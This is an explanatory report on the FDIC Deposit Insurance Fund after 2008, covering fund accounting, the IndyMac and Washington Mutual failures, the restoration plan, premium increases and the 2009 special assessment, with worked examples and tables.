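# Depletion and restoration of the FDIC Deposit Insurance Fund after 2008

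## How the Deposit Insurance Fund works

The Deposit Insurance Fund protects people and businesses that keep money in American banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which Congress created in 1933 after a wave of bank closures, manages the fund and draws on it whenever an insured bank fails. The money comes from regular premiums that banks pay and from interest on the US Treasury securities in which the FDIC invests those premiums. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions* explains that Congress appropriates no money for the fund. The FDIC may borrow from the Treasury, but banks then have to repay the loan through their premiums.

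Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks failed, according to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the financial crisis. By the end of 2009, the Deposit Insurance Fund's liabilities exceeded its assets by $20.9 billion, and the FDIC spent the following years rebuilding it with money from surviving banks. Proposals for AI developers to share the cost of a catastrophe raise a similar problem, since somebody has to refill the shared fund after a large loss empties it.

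### What happens when a bank fails

A bank's chartering authority, either a state or a federal regulator, closes the bank when it is insolvent, has almost no capital left or cannot meet withdrawals. The FDIC then acts in two legally separate roles, which its *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* describes. As insurer, it uses the fund to protect depositors, up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per category of account. As receiver, it takes over the failed bank's assets, sells them and divides the proceeds among the bank's creditors.

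Most depositors hardly notice when a bank fails. The FDIC usually has some weeks of warning, during which it invites healthy banks to submit sealed bids. The winner takes over the deposits and some or all of the failed bank's assets, and the fund pays it cash to cover the gap between the deposits and the value of those assets. If no bid is cheaper than liquidation, or there is no time for an auction, the FDIC pays insured depositors directly, generally on the next business day. Congress requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs the fund least, with an exception for failures that threaten the wider financial system.

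Once the fund has paid insured depositors, the FDIC takes over their claims on the failed bank. The receiver covers its own expenses first, and secured creditors have a claim on their collateral. Deposit claims come next, and the FDIC shares the proceeds with depositors whose balances exceeded the insurance limit, in proportion to their claims. General creditors receive something only if all deposit claims have been paid in full, and shareholders come last.

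Suppose a failed bank has $50 million of insured deposits, $10 million of uninsured deposits and no secured creditors. The receiver sells the assets and has $48 million left after expenses. That is 80 cents for each dollar of deposits, so the fund, which paid the insured depositors in full, gets back $40 million and the uninsured depositors get $8 million. The failure costs the fund $10 million, but the fund needs $50 million at the start, and selling a failed bank's assets can take a year or two.

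### Net worth and cash

Because of that delay, the fund's condition needs two separate measures. Its liquid assets are the cash and Treasury securities that the FDIC can spend at once on a failed bank. Its balance is its net worth:

**fund balance = assets − liabilities**

The fund's assets include liquid assets and claims on banks that have already failed. The FDIC records those claims at the amount it expects to recover, which is what it paid out minus an allowance for losses.

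The liabilities include the contingent loss reserve, which covers failures that have not happened yet. Under the accounting rules in the FDIC's *2009 Annual Report*, the FDIC books a reserve when a failure is probable and the loss can be reasonably estimated. It sorts weak banks by supervisory rating, balance sheet and projected capital, then applies expected failure and loss rates to them. Booking the reserve lowers the fund's balance but doesn't change the amount of cash it holds.

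The FDIC's estimate of losses from expected bank failures involves a good deal of judgment. Losses that are only "reasonably possible" are disclosed in a note rather than booked. At the end of 2009, the FDIC had booked $44.0 billion for expected failures and disclosed about $24 billion in further possible losses. Those possible losses exceeded the shortfall in the fund's balance at that date.

To judge whether the balance is large enough, the FDIC compares it with the deposits it insures:

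**reserve ratio = fund balance ÷ estimated insured deposits**

A ratio of 1.25 percent means the fund has $1.25 of net worth for every $100 of insured deposits. The fund was never meant to cover the failure of every bank at once. The ratio can fall or stay flat even in a year with no bank failures, because deposits grow. In the last quarter of 2007 the fund gained $659 million, according to the FDIC, while insured deposits rose by $49.3 billion. Keeping the ratio level with that much deposit growth took about $600 million of the gain, and the ratio did not move.

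### A small fund in three steps

This worked example uses the failed bank described above and a hypothetical fund that insures $4,000 million of deposits, holds $50 million in cash and Treasury securities, and owes nothing. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | Liquid assets | Claim on failed bank | Contingent loss reserve | Fund balance | Reserve ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
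| At the start | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.25% |
| FDIC expects the failure | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 1.00% |
| The bank fails | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 1.00% |
| The receiver sells the assets | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1.00% |

In the first step, the FDIC concludes that the bank will probably fail and that the fund will lose $10 million on it. The FDIC books a reserve for that loss, which lowers the fund's balance to $40 million before any money has left the fund.

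For simplicity, this example assumes that the receiver keeps all the assets when the bank fails. A healthy bank takes over the insured deposits, which remain insured, and the fund pays it $50 million in cash. In return, the fund acquires a claim for $50 million, worth $40 million after the allowance for losses. The FDIC removes the reserve, which is no longer needed. The fund's balance does not change on the day of the failure because the FDIC had already counted the loss, but the cash is gone. If a second bank failed the next morning, the fund would have a substantial positive balance but no means of paying.

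In the third step, the fund collects cash on its claim. If the estimate was right, the balance again does not change. If the assets bring in $42 million instead of the estimated $48 million, depositors as a group recover 70 cents on the dollar, the fund receives $35 million, and its balance falls by another $5 million.

The fund can also have a negative balance while it still has liquid assets. If, at the start of the example, the FDIC expects a group of banks to fail at a combined loss to the fund of $60 million, the reserve exceeds the fund's total assets. The balance is then minus $10 million and the reserve ratio minus 0.25 percent. The fund still has all $50 million of its liquid assets and can protect depositors when the first of those banks closes. The negative balance means that, if the forecast holds, banks will have to contribute at least another $10 million to cover the fund's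 losses.

The fund's balance can differ widely from the money it has available to spend. At the end of 2009, the fund had a balance of minus $20.9 billion but held $54.1 billion in unrestricted cash and $5.5 billion in Treasury securities, the FDIC reported. Most of the cash came from the $45.7 billion in premiums that banks paid in advance on December 30, but even without it the fund would have had about $14 billion to spend. At the end of 2023, after that year's large bank failures, the fund had a positive balance of $121.8 billion, but $97.8 billion of its $145.8 billion in assets consisted of claims on failed banks, according to comparative figures in the FDIC's *2024 Annual Report*. A year later, those claims had fallen to $32.3 billion.

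The two shortages need different remedies. A Treasury loan brings in cash but adds an equal debt, leaving the fund's balance unchanged. The balance rises only if the fund receives income or its losses are smaller than the FDIC had expected.

### What banks pay

The main source of income is the assessment, the premium that each insured bank owes:

**assessment = assessment rate × assessment base**

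The FDIC quotes annual premium rates in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percent, or one cent per $100. The FDIC bills quarterly and, under the system it introduced in 2007, collects the money at the end of the following quarter, so premiums normally arrive some months after the period they cover.

Riskier banks pay higher rates. From 2007 the FDIC sorted banks into four categories by their capital and their supervisory rating, a score from 1 (strongest) to 5 that examiners give based on factors such as asset quality, management and earnings. Most banks were in the safest category. Before the crisis, the rates were 5 to 7 basis points in the safest category and 10, 28 and 43 in the other three. These figures come from the FDIC's schedule for early 2009, minus the 7 basis points it had just added to every rate. A bank with an assessment base of $1 billion would have owed between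 $500,000 and $700,000 a year in the safest category and $4.3 million in the riskiest, before any credits.

Until April 2011, the assessment base was roughly a bank's domestic deposits. That left out other borrowing, including secured debt, which makes a failure more expensive for the fund because secured lenders are repaid first from their collateral. The base is now a bank's average total assets minus its average tangible equity, in effect everything it has financed with deposits and other borrowing. For a bank with $1.5 billion of assets, $150 million of tangible equity and $1 billion of domestic deposits, the change raised the base from about $1 billion to $1.35 billion. The FDIC adjusted its rates at the same time so that the industry's total bill stayed about the same.

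### The fund at the end of 2007

A 2006 law required the FDIC to set a reserve ratio target each year of between 1.15 and 1.50 percent. It chose 1.25 percent for 2007 and 2008. If the ratio fell below 1.15 percent, the FDIC had to adopt a restoration plan to return it to that minimum. If the ratio rose above 1.35 percent, the FDIC generally had to return half of the excess to the banks, and above 1.50 percent, all of it. Today the legal minimum is 1.35 percent and the target is 2 percent. RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025) gives the ratio in June 2025 as 1.36 percent, on a balance of $145.3 billion.

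At the end of 2007 the ratio was 1.22 percent. The FDIC's accounts for that year show a simple and very liquid fund, with $4.2 billion in cash and $46.6 billion in Treasury securities out of total assets of $53.0 billion. Liabilities were only $0.6 billion, which left a balance of $52.4 billion.

The fund had not grown relative to deposits during the good years, largely because from 1996 to 2006 Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks while the ratio was 1.25 percent or more. At least 90 percent of institutions effectively paid nothing. The 2006 law ended the ban but also gave $4.7 billion of credits to banks that had helped rebuild the fund's predecessors in the 1990s. By the end of 2007, banks had used about two thirds of these credits to offset their new premiums. Assessment income in 2007 was therefore $643 million, about 1.5 cents for every $100 of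 insured deposits and a quarter of what the fund earned in interest.

According to the Congressional Research Service, some economists had warned that a fund unable to build up reserves while banks are prosperous has to raise its charges steeply in a downturn, when banks can least afford them. The 2006 law was supposed to let the ratio climb gradually before the next downturn. There was little sense of urgency, since no bank had failed in 2005 or 2006 and only three failed in 2007.

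A loss of about $3 billion would have pushed the fund below its legal minimum of 1.15 percent of insured deposits. Its balance of $52.4 billion, at a ratio of 1.22 percent, implies about $4.3 trillion of insured deposits, and 1.15 percent of that is about $49.4 billion. Overdue loans were already rising fast, and in the last three months of 2007 they had their largest quarterly increase in 24 years of FDIC data. The fund's reserve for expected bank failures at that point was $124 million.

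## 2008 to early 2009: bank failures shrink the fund and a restoration plan begins

At the end of 2007, the FDIC had set aside $124 million for expected failures, which was far too little. Twenty-five banks failed in 2008, and the fund's balance fell by two thirds. The table shows the balance at the end of each quarter, in billions of dollars.

| | Fund balance | Liquid assets | Contingent loss reserve | Insured deposits | Reserve ratio |
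|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 0.1 | 4,292 | 1.22% |
| March 2008 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 0.6 | 4,438 | 1.19% |
| June 2008 | 45.2 | 52.5 | 10.6 | 4,468 | 1.01% |
| September 2008 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 4,548 | 0.76% |
| December 2008 | 17.3 | 28.9 | 24.0 | 4,760 | 0.36% |

In the first quarter of 2008, the fund's balance rose slightly, but insured deposits grew by $146 billion and the reserve ratio slipped. The balance began to fall in April, and by December the reserve ratio was at its lowest since 1993.

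The 0.36 percent reserve ratio overstated the fund's strength because the FDIC's estimate of insured deposits left out the coverage added in October 2008, when Congress temporarily raised the insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor. Congress had told the FDIC to ignore the increase when setting premiums.

### IndyMac

IndyMac, a California savings bank with $28 billion in assets, failed on July 11, 2008, but most of its effect on the fund's balance appears in the accounts for June, which went to the FDIC's board on August 21. The contingent loss reserve rose from $583 million to $10.59 billion during the second quarter. *Second Quarter 2008 CFO Report to the Board* (App and Edwards, 2008) attributed $8.9 billion of that to IndyMac.

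The fund's balance fell by $7.6 billion that quarter, while its liquid assets rose slightly. The balance would have fallen further without a $1.6 billion accounting gain on the fund's long-term Treasury securities. The FDIC could no longer say it would hold them to maturity, since it might have to sell them to pay for bank failures, so it revalued them at market prices.

In July 2008, the fund paid out $14.5 billion in cash for that month's three bank failures. Of that, $11.5 billion went to protect insured depositors and $3 billion to keep IndyMac running. The FDIC had moved IndyMac's insured deposits and nearly all its assets into a new bank, which the agency operated until it could sell it.

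The reserve stood at $11.7 billion at the end of September because the FDIC now expected many more banks to fail. Removing IndyMac after it failed would otherwise have left about $1.7 billion in the reserve for other banks.

The estimated loss on IndyMac also grew, to $10.7 billion by December. A group of investors bought the bank in March 2009, taking its deposits and $20.7 billion of its assets at a discount of $4.7 billion. The buyers agreed to absorb the first 20 percent of losses on a $13 billion mortgage portfolio, and the receivership kept most of the risk beyond that. The final cost therefore still depended on how many homeowners would default.

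### Banks that had failed and banks that might

The audited accounts for the year, in GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Funds' 2008 and 2007 Financial Statements* (2009), make it possible to separate actual failures from expected ones. (The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits the fund for Congress.) In billions of dollars, the year looked like this:

**52.4 opening balance + 7.7 income and investment gains − 1.0 operating costs − 41.8 losses = 17.3 closing balance**

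About $18 billion of the losses came from the 25 banks that failed, and IndyMac accounted for 60 percent of that. The other $24 billion or so came from an increase in the reserve for banks that were still open. Without any reserve, the balance would have been $41.3 billion and the ratio 0.87 percent, still below the legal minimum of 1.15 percent.

The reserve was also the hardest part of the accounts for the FDIC to predict. FDIC's *Risk Based Assessments* (2008), a rule published on December 22, projected a year-end balance of $28.0 billion, which was $10.7 billion too high. The FDIC had slightly overestimated the cost of the year's failures, but it had expected to need a reserve of $11.5 billion and ended up with $24.0 billion. App and Edwards's *Fourth Quarter 2008 CFO Report to the Board* (2009) first put the year-end balance at $18.9 billion and the ratio at 0.40 percent. The FDIC then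 added another $1.6 billion to the reserve, which accounts for the whole difference from the audited balance.

Part of the increase came from a change in method. According to GAO, the FDIC began to include banks whose finances resembled those of banks on its official problem list, and it assumed larger losses per failure after examining the loans of banks that had recently closed or were about to close. By May 20, 2009, another 33 banks had failed at an estimated cost of $4.5 billion, less than a fifth of the reserve. But 140 banks failed in all of 2009, and the reserve proved too small. The FDIC had also disclosed $25.1 billion of possible losses that it had not booked, more than the fund's balance.

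### Why Washington Mutual cost the fund nothing

Washington Mutual was ten times the size of IndyMac. It had $299 billion in assets and $188 billion in deposits when its regulator closed it on September 25, 2008. Its failure remains the largest in the FDIC's history. Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chair at the time, called it "the big one that everybody was worried about" (PBS, 2008).

Washington Mutual had a buyer the same night. The FDIC announced in *JPMorgan Chase Acquires Banking Operations of Washington Mutual* (2008) that JPMorgan had paid $1.9 billion and that all depositors were safe, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. App and Edwards (2008) recorded no loss to the fund from the failure in *Third Quarter 2008 CFO Report to the Board*.

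The fund usually has to pay the buyer of a failed bank, but Washington Mutual's deposits equaled only 63 percent of its assets. Shareholders and other lenders had financed the rest, and JPMorgan did not take on the claims of shareholders or of senior and subordinated debt holders. JPMorgan planned to write down the bank's loans by about $31 billion, according to MPR News' *JPMorgan Chase buys WaMu assets after FDIC seizure* (2008). After that write-down, about $268 billion of assets remained against $188 billion of deposits. This margin was wide, although depositors could not have counted on all of it because secured lenders had first claim on their collateral.

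IndyMac's deposits equaled about 68 percent of its assets, a share similar to Washington Mutual's, so the two banks' funding doesn't explain the difference. The value of their assets explains more of it. JPMorgan's write-down was about 10 percent of Washington Mutual's assets, while the fund's loss on IndyMac was 38 percent of its assets. IndyMac also had no immediate buyer.

PBS estimated that the sale of Washington Mutual saved the FDIC around $31 billion. This is probably too high, because it treats JPMorgan's write-down as a loss to the fund, and in a liquidation shareholders and general creditors would have absorbed losses before depositors did. The fund still avoided a potentially large loss. The other 24 banks that failed in 2008 had combined assets of about $62 billion and cost the fund 29 cents per dollar of assets. At a tenth of that loss rate, Washington Mutual would have cost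 the fund almost $9 billion, as much as the first estimate for IndyMac.

The result of WaMu's sale to JPMorgan was not quite final in 2008, because the FDIC had agreed to cover certain liabilities. Fortune's *FDIC faces costly WaMu claim* (2010) cited an estimate of $6 billion for JPMorgan's claims. The FDIC told the magazine that it had not publicly revised its loss estimate.

### The duty to adopt a plan

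The FDIC had to adopt a restoration plan if the reserve ratio fell below 1.15 percent or if it expected the ratio to do so within six months. The plan had to restore the ratio within five years, except in "extraordinary circumstances".

The June ratio of 1.01 percent triggered this duty, and the $8.9 billion reserve for IndyMac was enough on its own to cause that. Without the reserve, the ratio would have been about 1.21 percent. The ratio measures net worth rather than liquid assets, so the duty arose even though the fund had more liquid assets than at the start of the year.

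The FDIC's board adopted the plan on October 7, 2008. Under the FDIC's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Restoration Plan* (2008), the agency would raise premiums, update its forecasts at least twice a year, and change rates again if the fund was not recovering as planned. Banks could keep using their remaining credits against premiums because so few credits were left. The deadline for restoring the fund was December 31, 2013, the first quarter-end after five full years.

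The necessary premiums depended on how much the coming failures would cost. Arthur Murton, the FDIC's director of insurance and research, set out the board's options in *Restoration Plan, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Risk-Based Assessments* (2008). He calculated the lowest starting rate for the safest banks that would meet the deadline if insured deposits grew by 5 percent a year.

| Cost of failures, 2008 to 2013 | $20bn | $30bn | $40bn | $50bn | $60bn | $70bn |
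|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rate needed (basis points) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 16 |

FDIC staff expected $40 billion in losses, which required 9 basis points, and proposed 10 to leave a margin. Less than five months later, in March 2009, Murton (2009), in *Current Issues in Deposit Insurance*, told a Senate subcommittee that the most likely cost for 2009 to 2013 was $65 billion. Adding the $18 billion lost in 2008 gives $83 billion, more than double the October forecast and well above the highest figure in the table.

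### Seven basis points

The first increase took effect on January 1, 2009 and added 7 basis points to every bank's annual rate for one quarter.

| Risk category | Rate before (basis points) | Rate in first quarter of 2009 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (safest) | 5 to 7 | 12 to 14 | 100 to 140% |
| II | 10 | 17 | 70% |
| III | 28 | 35 | 25% |
| IV (riskiest) | 43 | 50 | 16% |

A bank with an assessment base of $1 billion owed an extra $175,000 for the quarter, whatever its risk category. Banks in the safest category, about 91 percent of the total, had by far the largest percentage increase. The FDIC had wanted riskier banks to bear more of the increase but could not get its data and billing systems ready before April. From the second quarter, most banks paid between 12 and 16 basis points before adjustments, which raised the rate for banks that relied heavily on secured borrowing or brokered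 deposits.

The FDIC expected the 7-basis-point increase to bring in about $1.2 billion for the quarter, on top of the roughly $1.1 billion that the old rates would have raised. It projected a reserve ratio of 0.63 percent at the end of March with the increase and 0.60 percent without it. Doubling premiums would therefore raise the ratio by only 0.03 percentage points, at a time when a single revision of the loss reserve could move it by ten times as much.

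### From five years to seven

On February 27, 2009, the FDIC gave itself two more years to restore the fund, until December 31, 2015. Banks and their trade groups had criticized the proposed premiums and urged the agency to use the exception for extraordinary circumstances. The FDIC's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Amended Restoration Plan* (2009) cited the strain on banks, the state of the credit markets and the likelihood of a long recession as reasons for the extension. In the last quarter of 2008, the banking industry had its largest loss in 25 years of quarterly data.

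The 2006 law directed the FDIC to avoid sharp premium increases in bad times, but it also required the agency to rebuild a depleted fund within five years. These aims were hard to reconcile in a crisis because the large losses that deplete the fund usually come in bad times.

The burden on banks was heavier than the FDIC had first calculated. In October Murton had estimated that the higher rates would reduce the industry's 2009 pre-tax income by 5.6 percent and push three banks' equity below 4 percent of assets. The increase was worth roughly $5 billion a year, so the estimate implies pre-tax income of around $90 billion. But banks had earned only $5.0 billion after tax in the second quarter of 2008, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Second Quarter 2008* (2008), and the FDIC reported $1.7 billion for the third. An extra $1.2 billion per quarter was large relative to those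 profits.

By a rough calculation, extending the deadline by two years saved banks about $4.3 billion a year, nearly as much as the 7 basis point increase would raise in a full year. This assumes that insured deposits grow by 5 percent a year from the end of 2008, and that failures through 2013 cost $41 billion beyond the reserve already booked (the $65 billion forecast minus $24 billion). To reach 1.15 percent by the end of 2013, the fund would need about $94 billion of net income before those losses, or $18.7 billion a year. With a deadline at the end of 2015 and no further losses after 2013, it would need about $101 billion, or $14.4 billion a year.

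Healthy banks had to pay for most of the fund's rebuilding. Murton told the senators that there was "only so much burden that we can place on weaker banks" before premiums made them insolvent and cost the fund even more.

Murton also asked Congress to reconsider the rebates the FDIC had to pay when the ratio exceeded 1.35 percent, because they kept the fund from growing in good years. The rebates did not cause the 2008 shortfall, since the ratio had never reached 1.35 percent while that rule was in force. Even a fund at the legal ceiling of 1.50 percent would have started 2008 with only $12 billion more. After the same losses, it would have ended the year at about 0.62 percent, still far below the minimum.

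The longer deadline added no money to the fund and left it low for longer. The balance was $17.3 billion, and the further losses that the FDIC had listed as possible could wipe it out. The FDIC therefore adopted a one-time charge of 20 basis points on all banks on the same day it extended the deadline.

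## February to September 2009: the special assessment

On February 27, 2009, the FDIC's board approved a special assessment, a one-time charge on top of banks' regular premiums. Each bank was to pay 20 basis points of its regular assessment base, roughly its domestic deposits, on September 30. For most banks that was more than a full year of premiums, even at the higher regular rates due to start in April. FDIC officials expected the charge to raise $15 billion, according to American Banker's *FDIC's New Assessment Lambasted as Unfair* (2009). That would bring the fund's premium income for 2009 to about $27 billion, up from $3 billion in 2008.

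A special assessment raises the fund's balance faster than regular premiums do. The FDIC records regular premiums as income quarter by quarter, but it records a special assessment in full on the day banks become liable for it. In 2009 that day was June 30, three months before the money was due. Banks record the whole cost on the same day, which immediately reduces their profits.

The law lets the FDIC levy special assessments to repay loans from the Treasury or insured banks, or for any other purpose it considers necessary. The FDIC relied on that last provision in 2009. It issued the charge as an interim rule, with 30 days for public comment before the terms became final. The rule also let the board charge up to 10 basis points more at the end of any later quarter if the reserve ratio was falling toward zero. The board approved the rule four to one. John Reich, who headed the agency that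 supervised savings banks, voted against it.

### The fear of a balance near zero

FDIC staff expected regular premiums to fall short of the year's losses. Murton (2009) told the board in *Final Rule on Risk-Based Assessments; Amended Restoration Plan* that without more revenue the reserve ratio would fall close to zero in 2009 or turn negative. The special assessment would add about 0.32 percentage points, nearly as much as the whole ratio at the end of 2008.

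The FDIC could still have paid depositors with a fund balance of zero, because it had liquid assets and could borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury. But its staff worried that a balance near zero might make people doubt that the agency could close failing banks quickly and protect deposits. Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chair, told American Banker that the press watched the reserve ratio very closely and that without the special assessment "we would be flirting far too close with zero."

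Bair also wanted to avoid the Treasury loan. At the board meeting she warned that turning to taxpayers could start a new debate about the government's role in running insured banks. Murton's staff thought the credit line should be reserved for unforeseen losses and that banks should cover the losses the FDIC could already project.

It is hard to tell how much depositors cared about the fund's balance. Between June 2008 and June 2009 the reserve ratio fell from 1.01 to 0.22 percent, yet domestic deposits grew by 7.5 percent, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2009) for the second quarter. Congress raised the insurance limit during that time, which made many customers' deposits safer regardless of the fund's condition. The fund's balance was still positive, so the figures don't show how people would have reacted to a negative one.

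### What the banks objected to

The charge was expensive for an industry with little profit. Murton's staff estimated that it would reduce the 2009 pre-tax income of profitable banks by 10 to 13 percent, on top of the 6 to 8 percent that regular premiums would take. They also expected it to push the equity of 9 to 13 banks below 4 percent of assets.

Small banks objected most strongly. Jeffrey Gerhart, who ran a Nebraska bank with $30 million in assets, estimated that the premium would exceed half of his bank's earnings for the previous year. Noah Wilcox, the head of a small Minnesota bank, asked why his bank had to pay under the same formula as Citibank, whose parent company had received more government support on the day of the vote.

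Small banks had a structural reason to complain. They finance themselves largely with deposits, while large banks also borrow heavily in ways that the regular assessment base left out. A small bank therefore paid more for each dollar of assets than a large bank charged the same rate. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group for small banks, asked the FDIC to charge premiums on total liabilities instead. It also wanted a separate charge on banks whose failure could threaten the financial system. Bair replied that the law barred the FDIC from discriminating against banks because of their size.

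The FDIC received more than 14,000 comments on the interim rule. Most of the writers accepted that banks stood behind the fund but wanted to pay less or pay later. The FDIC answered their proposals in the final rule, which it published in the Federal Register as *Special Assessments* (2009):

- **Borrow from the banks.** Like a Treasury loan, this would not raise the fund's balance.
- **Sell the banks a stake in the fund.** Credit unions own part of their own insurance fund in this way. The FDIC had no legal power to issue equity, and banks would have had to write down their stakes as the fund lost money, as credit unions had recently done.
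- **Issue long-term bonds.** The government had used a special company to do this during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The FDIC agreed that bonds could spread the cost over many years, but it would have needed a new law that Congress was not considering.
- **Use the Treasury's bank rescue money.** The FDIC had no access to it.

Several commenters worried that the special assessment would weaken a bank's earnings and lead examiners to lower its rating, which would raise its regular premiums and weaken its earnings further. The FDIC promised to instruct examiners to disregard the charge when they rated banks.

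Commenters disagreed about whether weak banks should pay more or less than strong ones. Many wanted riskier banks to bear a larger share, while some national trade groups pointed out that each additional failure would raise the cost of refilling the fund. The FDIC kept a flat rate because it thought a risk-based special assessment, on top of regular premiums, would cost the weakest banks too much.

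### The final rule

On May 22 the board replaced the 20-basis-point charge with a smaller one on a different base:

**special assessment = 0.05% × (total assets − Tier 1 capital), but no more than 0.10% × regular assessment base**

Tier 1 capital is a bank's core capital, mainly shareholders' equity. The FDIC subtracted it from total assets so that banks would not pay more for holding more capital to absorb losses. The remainder is roughly everything a bank owes, including the borrowing that the regular assessment base excluded.

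The cap limited the bill for banks with few domestic deposits. It applied when a bank's assets minus Tier 1 capital were more than twice its regular assessment base. Without the cap, the charge would have raised about $6.1 billion, by a rough calculation from the industry's total assets and average capital ratio. With the cap, the FDIC expected to raise about $5.5 billion, equivalent to a charge of 7⅓ basis points on the regular base.

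Changing the base required no new law. Congress had defined the assessment base in terms of deposits, but it repealed that definition in 1991 without replacing it. The FDIC concluded that it could choose a suitable base itself.

The board could repeat the charge on September 30 and December 31, at up to 5 basis points each time and with the same cap. It could do so only if the reserve ratio was close to or below zero, or low enough in the board's view to damage public confidence. Staff would estimate the ratio shortly before the end of the quarter, and the board would announce any new charge by the quarter's last day. Some trade groups and a large bank wanted another round of public comments first. The FDIC refused, arguing that acting quickly on fresh data would make an unnecessary charge less likely. The power expired on January 1, 2010.

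Bair told banks to plan for a second payment, American Banker reported in *FDIC Asset Levy May Not Be Its Last*. The FDIC called another charge "probable" in the final rule.

### Why the FDIC cut the charge

The main reason for the reduction was the larger Treasury credit line. In March, Murton had told senators that a larger line would allow the FDIC to reduce the special assessment, and BankBeat's *FDIC may cut special assessment in half* reported that the rate might fall to 10 basis points. Congress raised the limit from $30 billion to $100 billion on May 20, two days before the board's vote, with a temporary option to go higher.

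The original $15 billion had to cover both the losses that the FDIC projected and a margin for losses it could not foresee. A credit line adds nothing to the fund's balance, but Murton (2009) argued in *Final Rule on Special Assessment* that the larger one could now provide the margin in place of revenue. Banks would still pay for the projected losses.

Since October 2008, the FDIC had charged a fee to guarantee new debt issued by banks and their parent companies, under a program meant to revive credit markets. In 2009 it added a surcharge to that fee, which gave the fund another source of income. App and Edwards (2009) reported in *Third Quarter 2009 CFO Report to the Board* that the fund's other revenue in the first nine months of 2009 was $681 million higher than a year earlier, largely because of the surcharge. This was small compared with the roughly $9.5 billion by which the FDIC had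 cut the special assessment.

The protests also contributed to the reduction. Insurance Journal's *FDIC* (2009) noted that small banks had powerful allies in Congress, which was then considering the FDIC's request for a larger credit line. The FDIC acknowledged that the original charge would have been a significant expense for banks and left them with less to lend. It estimated that the smaller charge would reduce profitable banks' pre-tax income by 5.1 percent and push two banks below the 4 percent equity level.

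This left the fund with a much thinner margin. Staff expected its balance at the end of 2009 to be positive but close to zero. They also projected that the reserve ratio would not return to 1.15 percent until 2016, a year after the deadline the board had set in February. The board could still raise regular premiums later to make up the difference.

### Two banks under the two rules

The example below compares a small bank financed mostly with deposits and a large bank that relies more on other borrowing. Both are hypothetical.

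| | Small bank | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Tier 1 capital | $90 million | $70 billion |
| Regular assessment base | $800 million | $400 billion |
| **Interim rule:** 20 basis points of regular base | **$1.6 million** | **$800 million** |
| 5 basis points of assets minus Tier 1 capital | $455,000 | $465 million |
| Cap: 10 basis points of regular base | $800,000 | $400 million |
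| **Final rule:** the lower of the two amounts | **$455,000** | **$400 million** |

The small bank's bill falls by 72 percent and the large bank's by 50 percent. Without the cap, the large bank's bill would have fallen by only 42 percent.

Under the interim rule, the small bank would have paid 16 cents per $100 of assets and the large bank 8 cents. Under the final rule, they paid about 4.6 cents and 4 cents. The small bank still paid slightly more because the cap lowered the large bank's assessment.

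The lower total reduces both banks' bills, which obscures the effect of the new base. If the FDIC had raised the same $5.5 billion by charging 7⅓ basis points on the regular base, the small bank would have owed about $587,000 and the large bank about $293 million. Compared with those amounts, the final rule reduces the small bank's bill by 22 percent and increases the large bank's by 36 percent.

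If the board had repeated the charge once and neither bank's figures had changed, the large bank would have paid $800 million in total, the same as under the interim rule. The small bank would have paid $910,000, far less than the interim rule's $1.6 million. The cap ensured that two charges would cost no bank more than the interim rule.

### Who paid more

The FDIC calculated that the 4,479 banks with no more than $165 million in assets, over half of all insured institutions, paid 2.8 percent of the special assessment under the new base. They would have paid 3.8 percent under the regular base.

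The smaller total saved these banks much more money than the new base did. Their share of a $15 billion charge would have averaged about $127,000 per bank. Cutting the total to $5.5 billion lowered that average to about $47,000, and changing the base lowered it to about $34,000.

John Dugan, the Comptroller of the Currency, had supported the interim rule in February but cast the only vote against the final one. His agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervised national banks. He objected in an OCC statement that larger banks would pay 76 percent of the special assessment, compared with nearly 70 percent of regular premiums. Yet most of the fund's losses came from smaller banks. The failed banks that had cost the fund money in recent years had average assets of $2.4 billion, and staff expected the next failures to be similar in size.

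Dugan was right about the fund's own losses, since Washington Mutual had cost it nothing. But the small banks were arguing that large institutions had caused the economic crisis in which smaller banks were now failing. They could also point to the government aid that some of those institutions were receiving outside the deposit insurance system. Several large banks replied that a fund that insures deposits should base its charges on deposits.

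The FDIC wrote that the special assessment was meant to rebuild the fund, not to reflect each bank's risk of failure, and that the new base balanced the burden better. The disputed shift from smaller to larger banks was also modest, at 6 percent of a $5.5 billion charge, or about $330 million.

### A negative balance by September

The FDIC recorded the $5.5 billion special assessment on June 30. The fund's reserve ratio still fell during the second quarter, from 0.27 to 0.22 percent, and its balance ended the quarter at $10.4 billion. Without the assessment, the balance would have been about $4.9 billion, or 0.10 percent of insured deposits.

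Banks reported a combined loss of $3.7 billion for the same quarter, which the FDIC revised to $4.3 billion in its *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2009) for the third quarter. Bad loans were the main cause, as banks set aside $66.9 billion for loan losses, about twelve times the special assessment. The FDIC (2009) said in a press release that banks had made a small operating profit even after paying the charge, before $4.1 billion in one-time losses and other items. On the original figures, the industry would have roughly broken even or made a small profit without the special assessment, depending on how much tax the charge saved.

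The banks paid on schedule at the end of September, but by then the fund's balance had fallen below zero. On September 30 it stood at minus $8.2 billion, and the reserve ratio was minus 0.16 percent. App and Edwards's figures for the first nine months of the year, in billions of dollars, explain the change:

**17.3 opening balance + 14.7 premiums − 39.9 provisions for losses − 0.3 other items = −8.2 closing balance**

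The $14.7 billion in premiums includes the special assessment. Regular premiums for the nine months were $9.2 billion, several times as much as a year earlier, because rates had risen and many banks had moved into riskier categories. But provisions for losses, the amounts the fund charged against its balance for failed and failing banks, were more than two and a half times its premium income.

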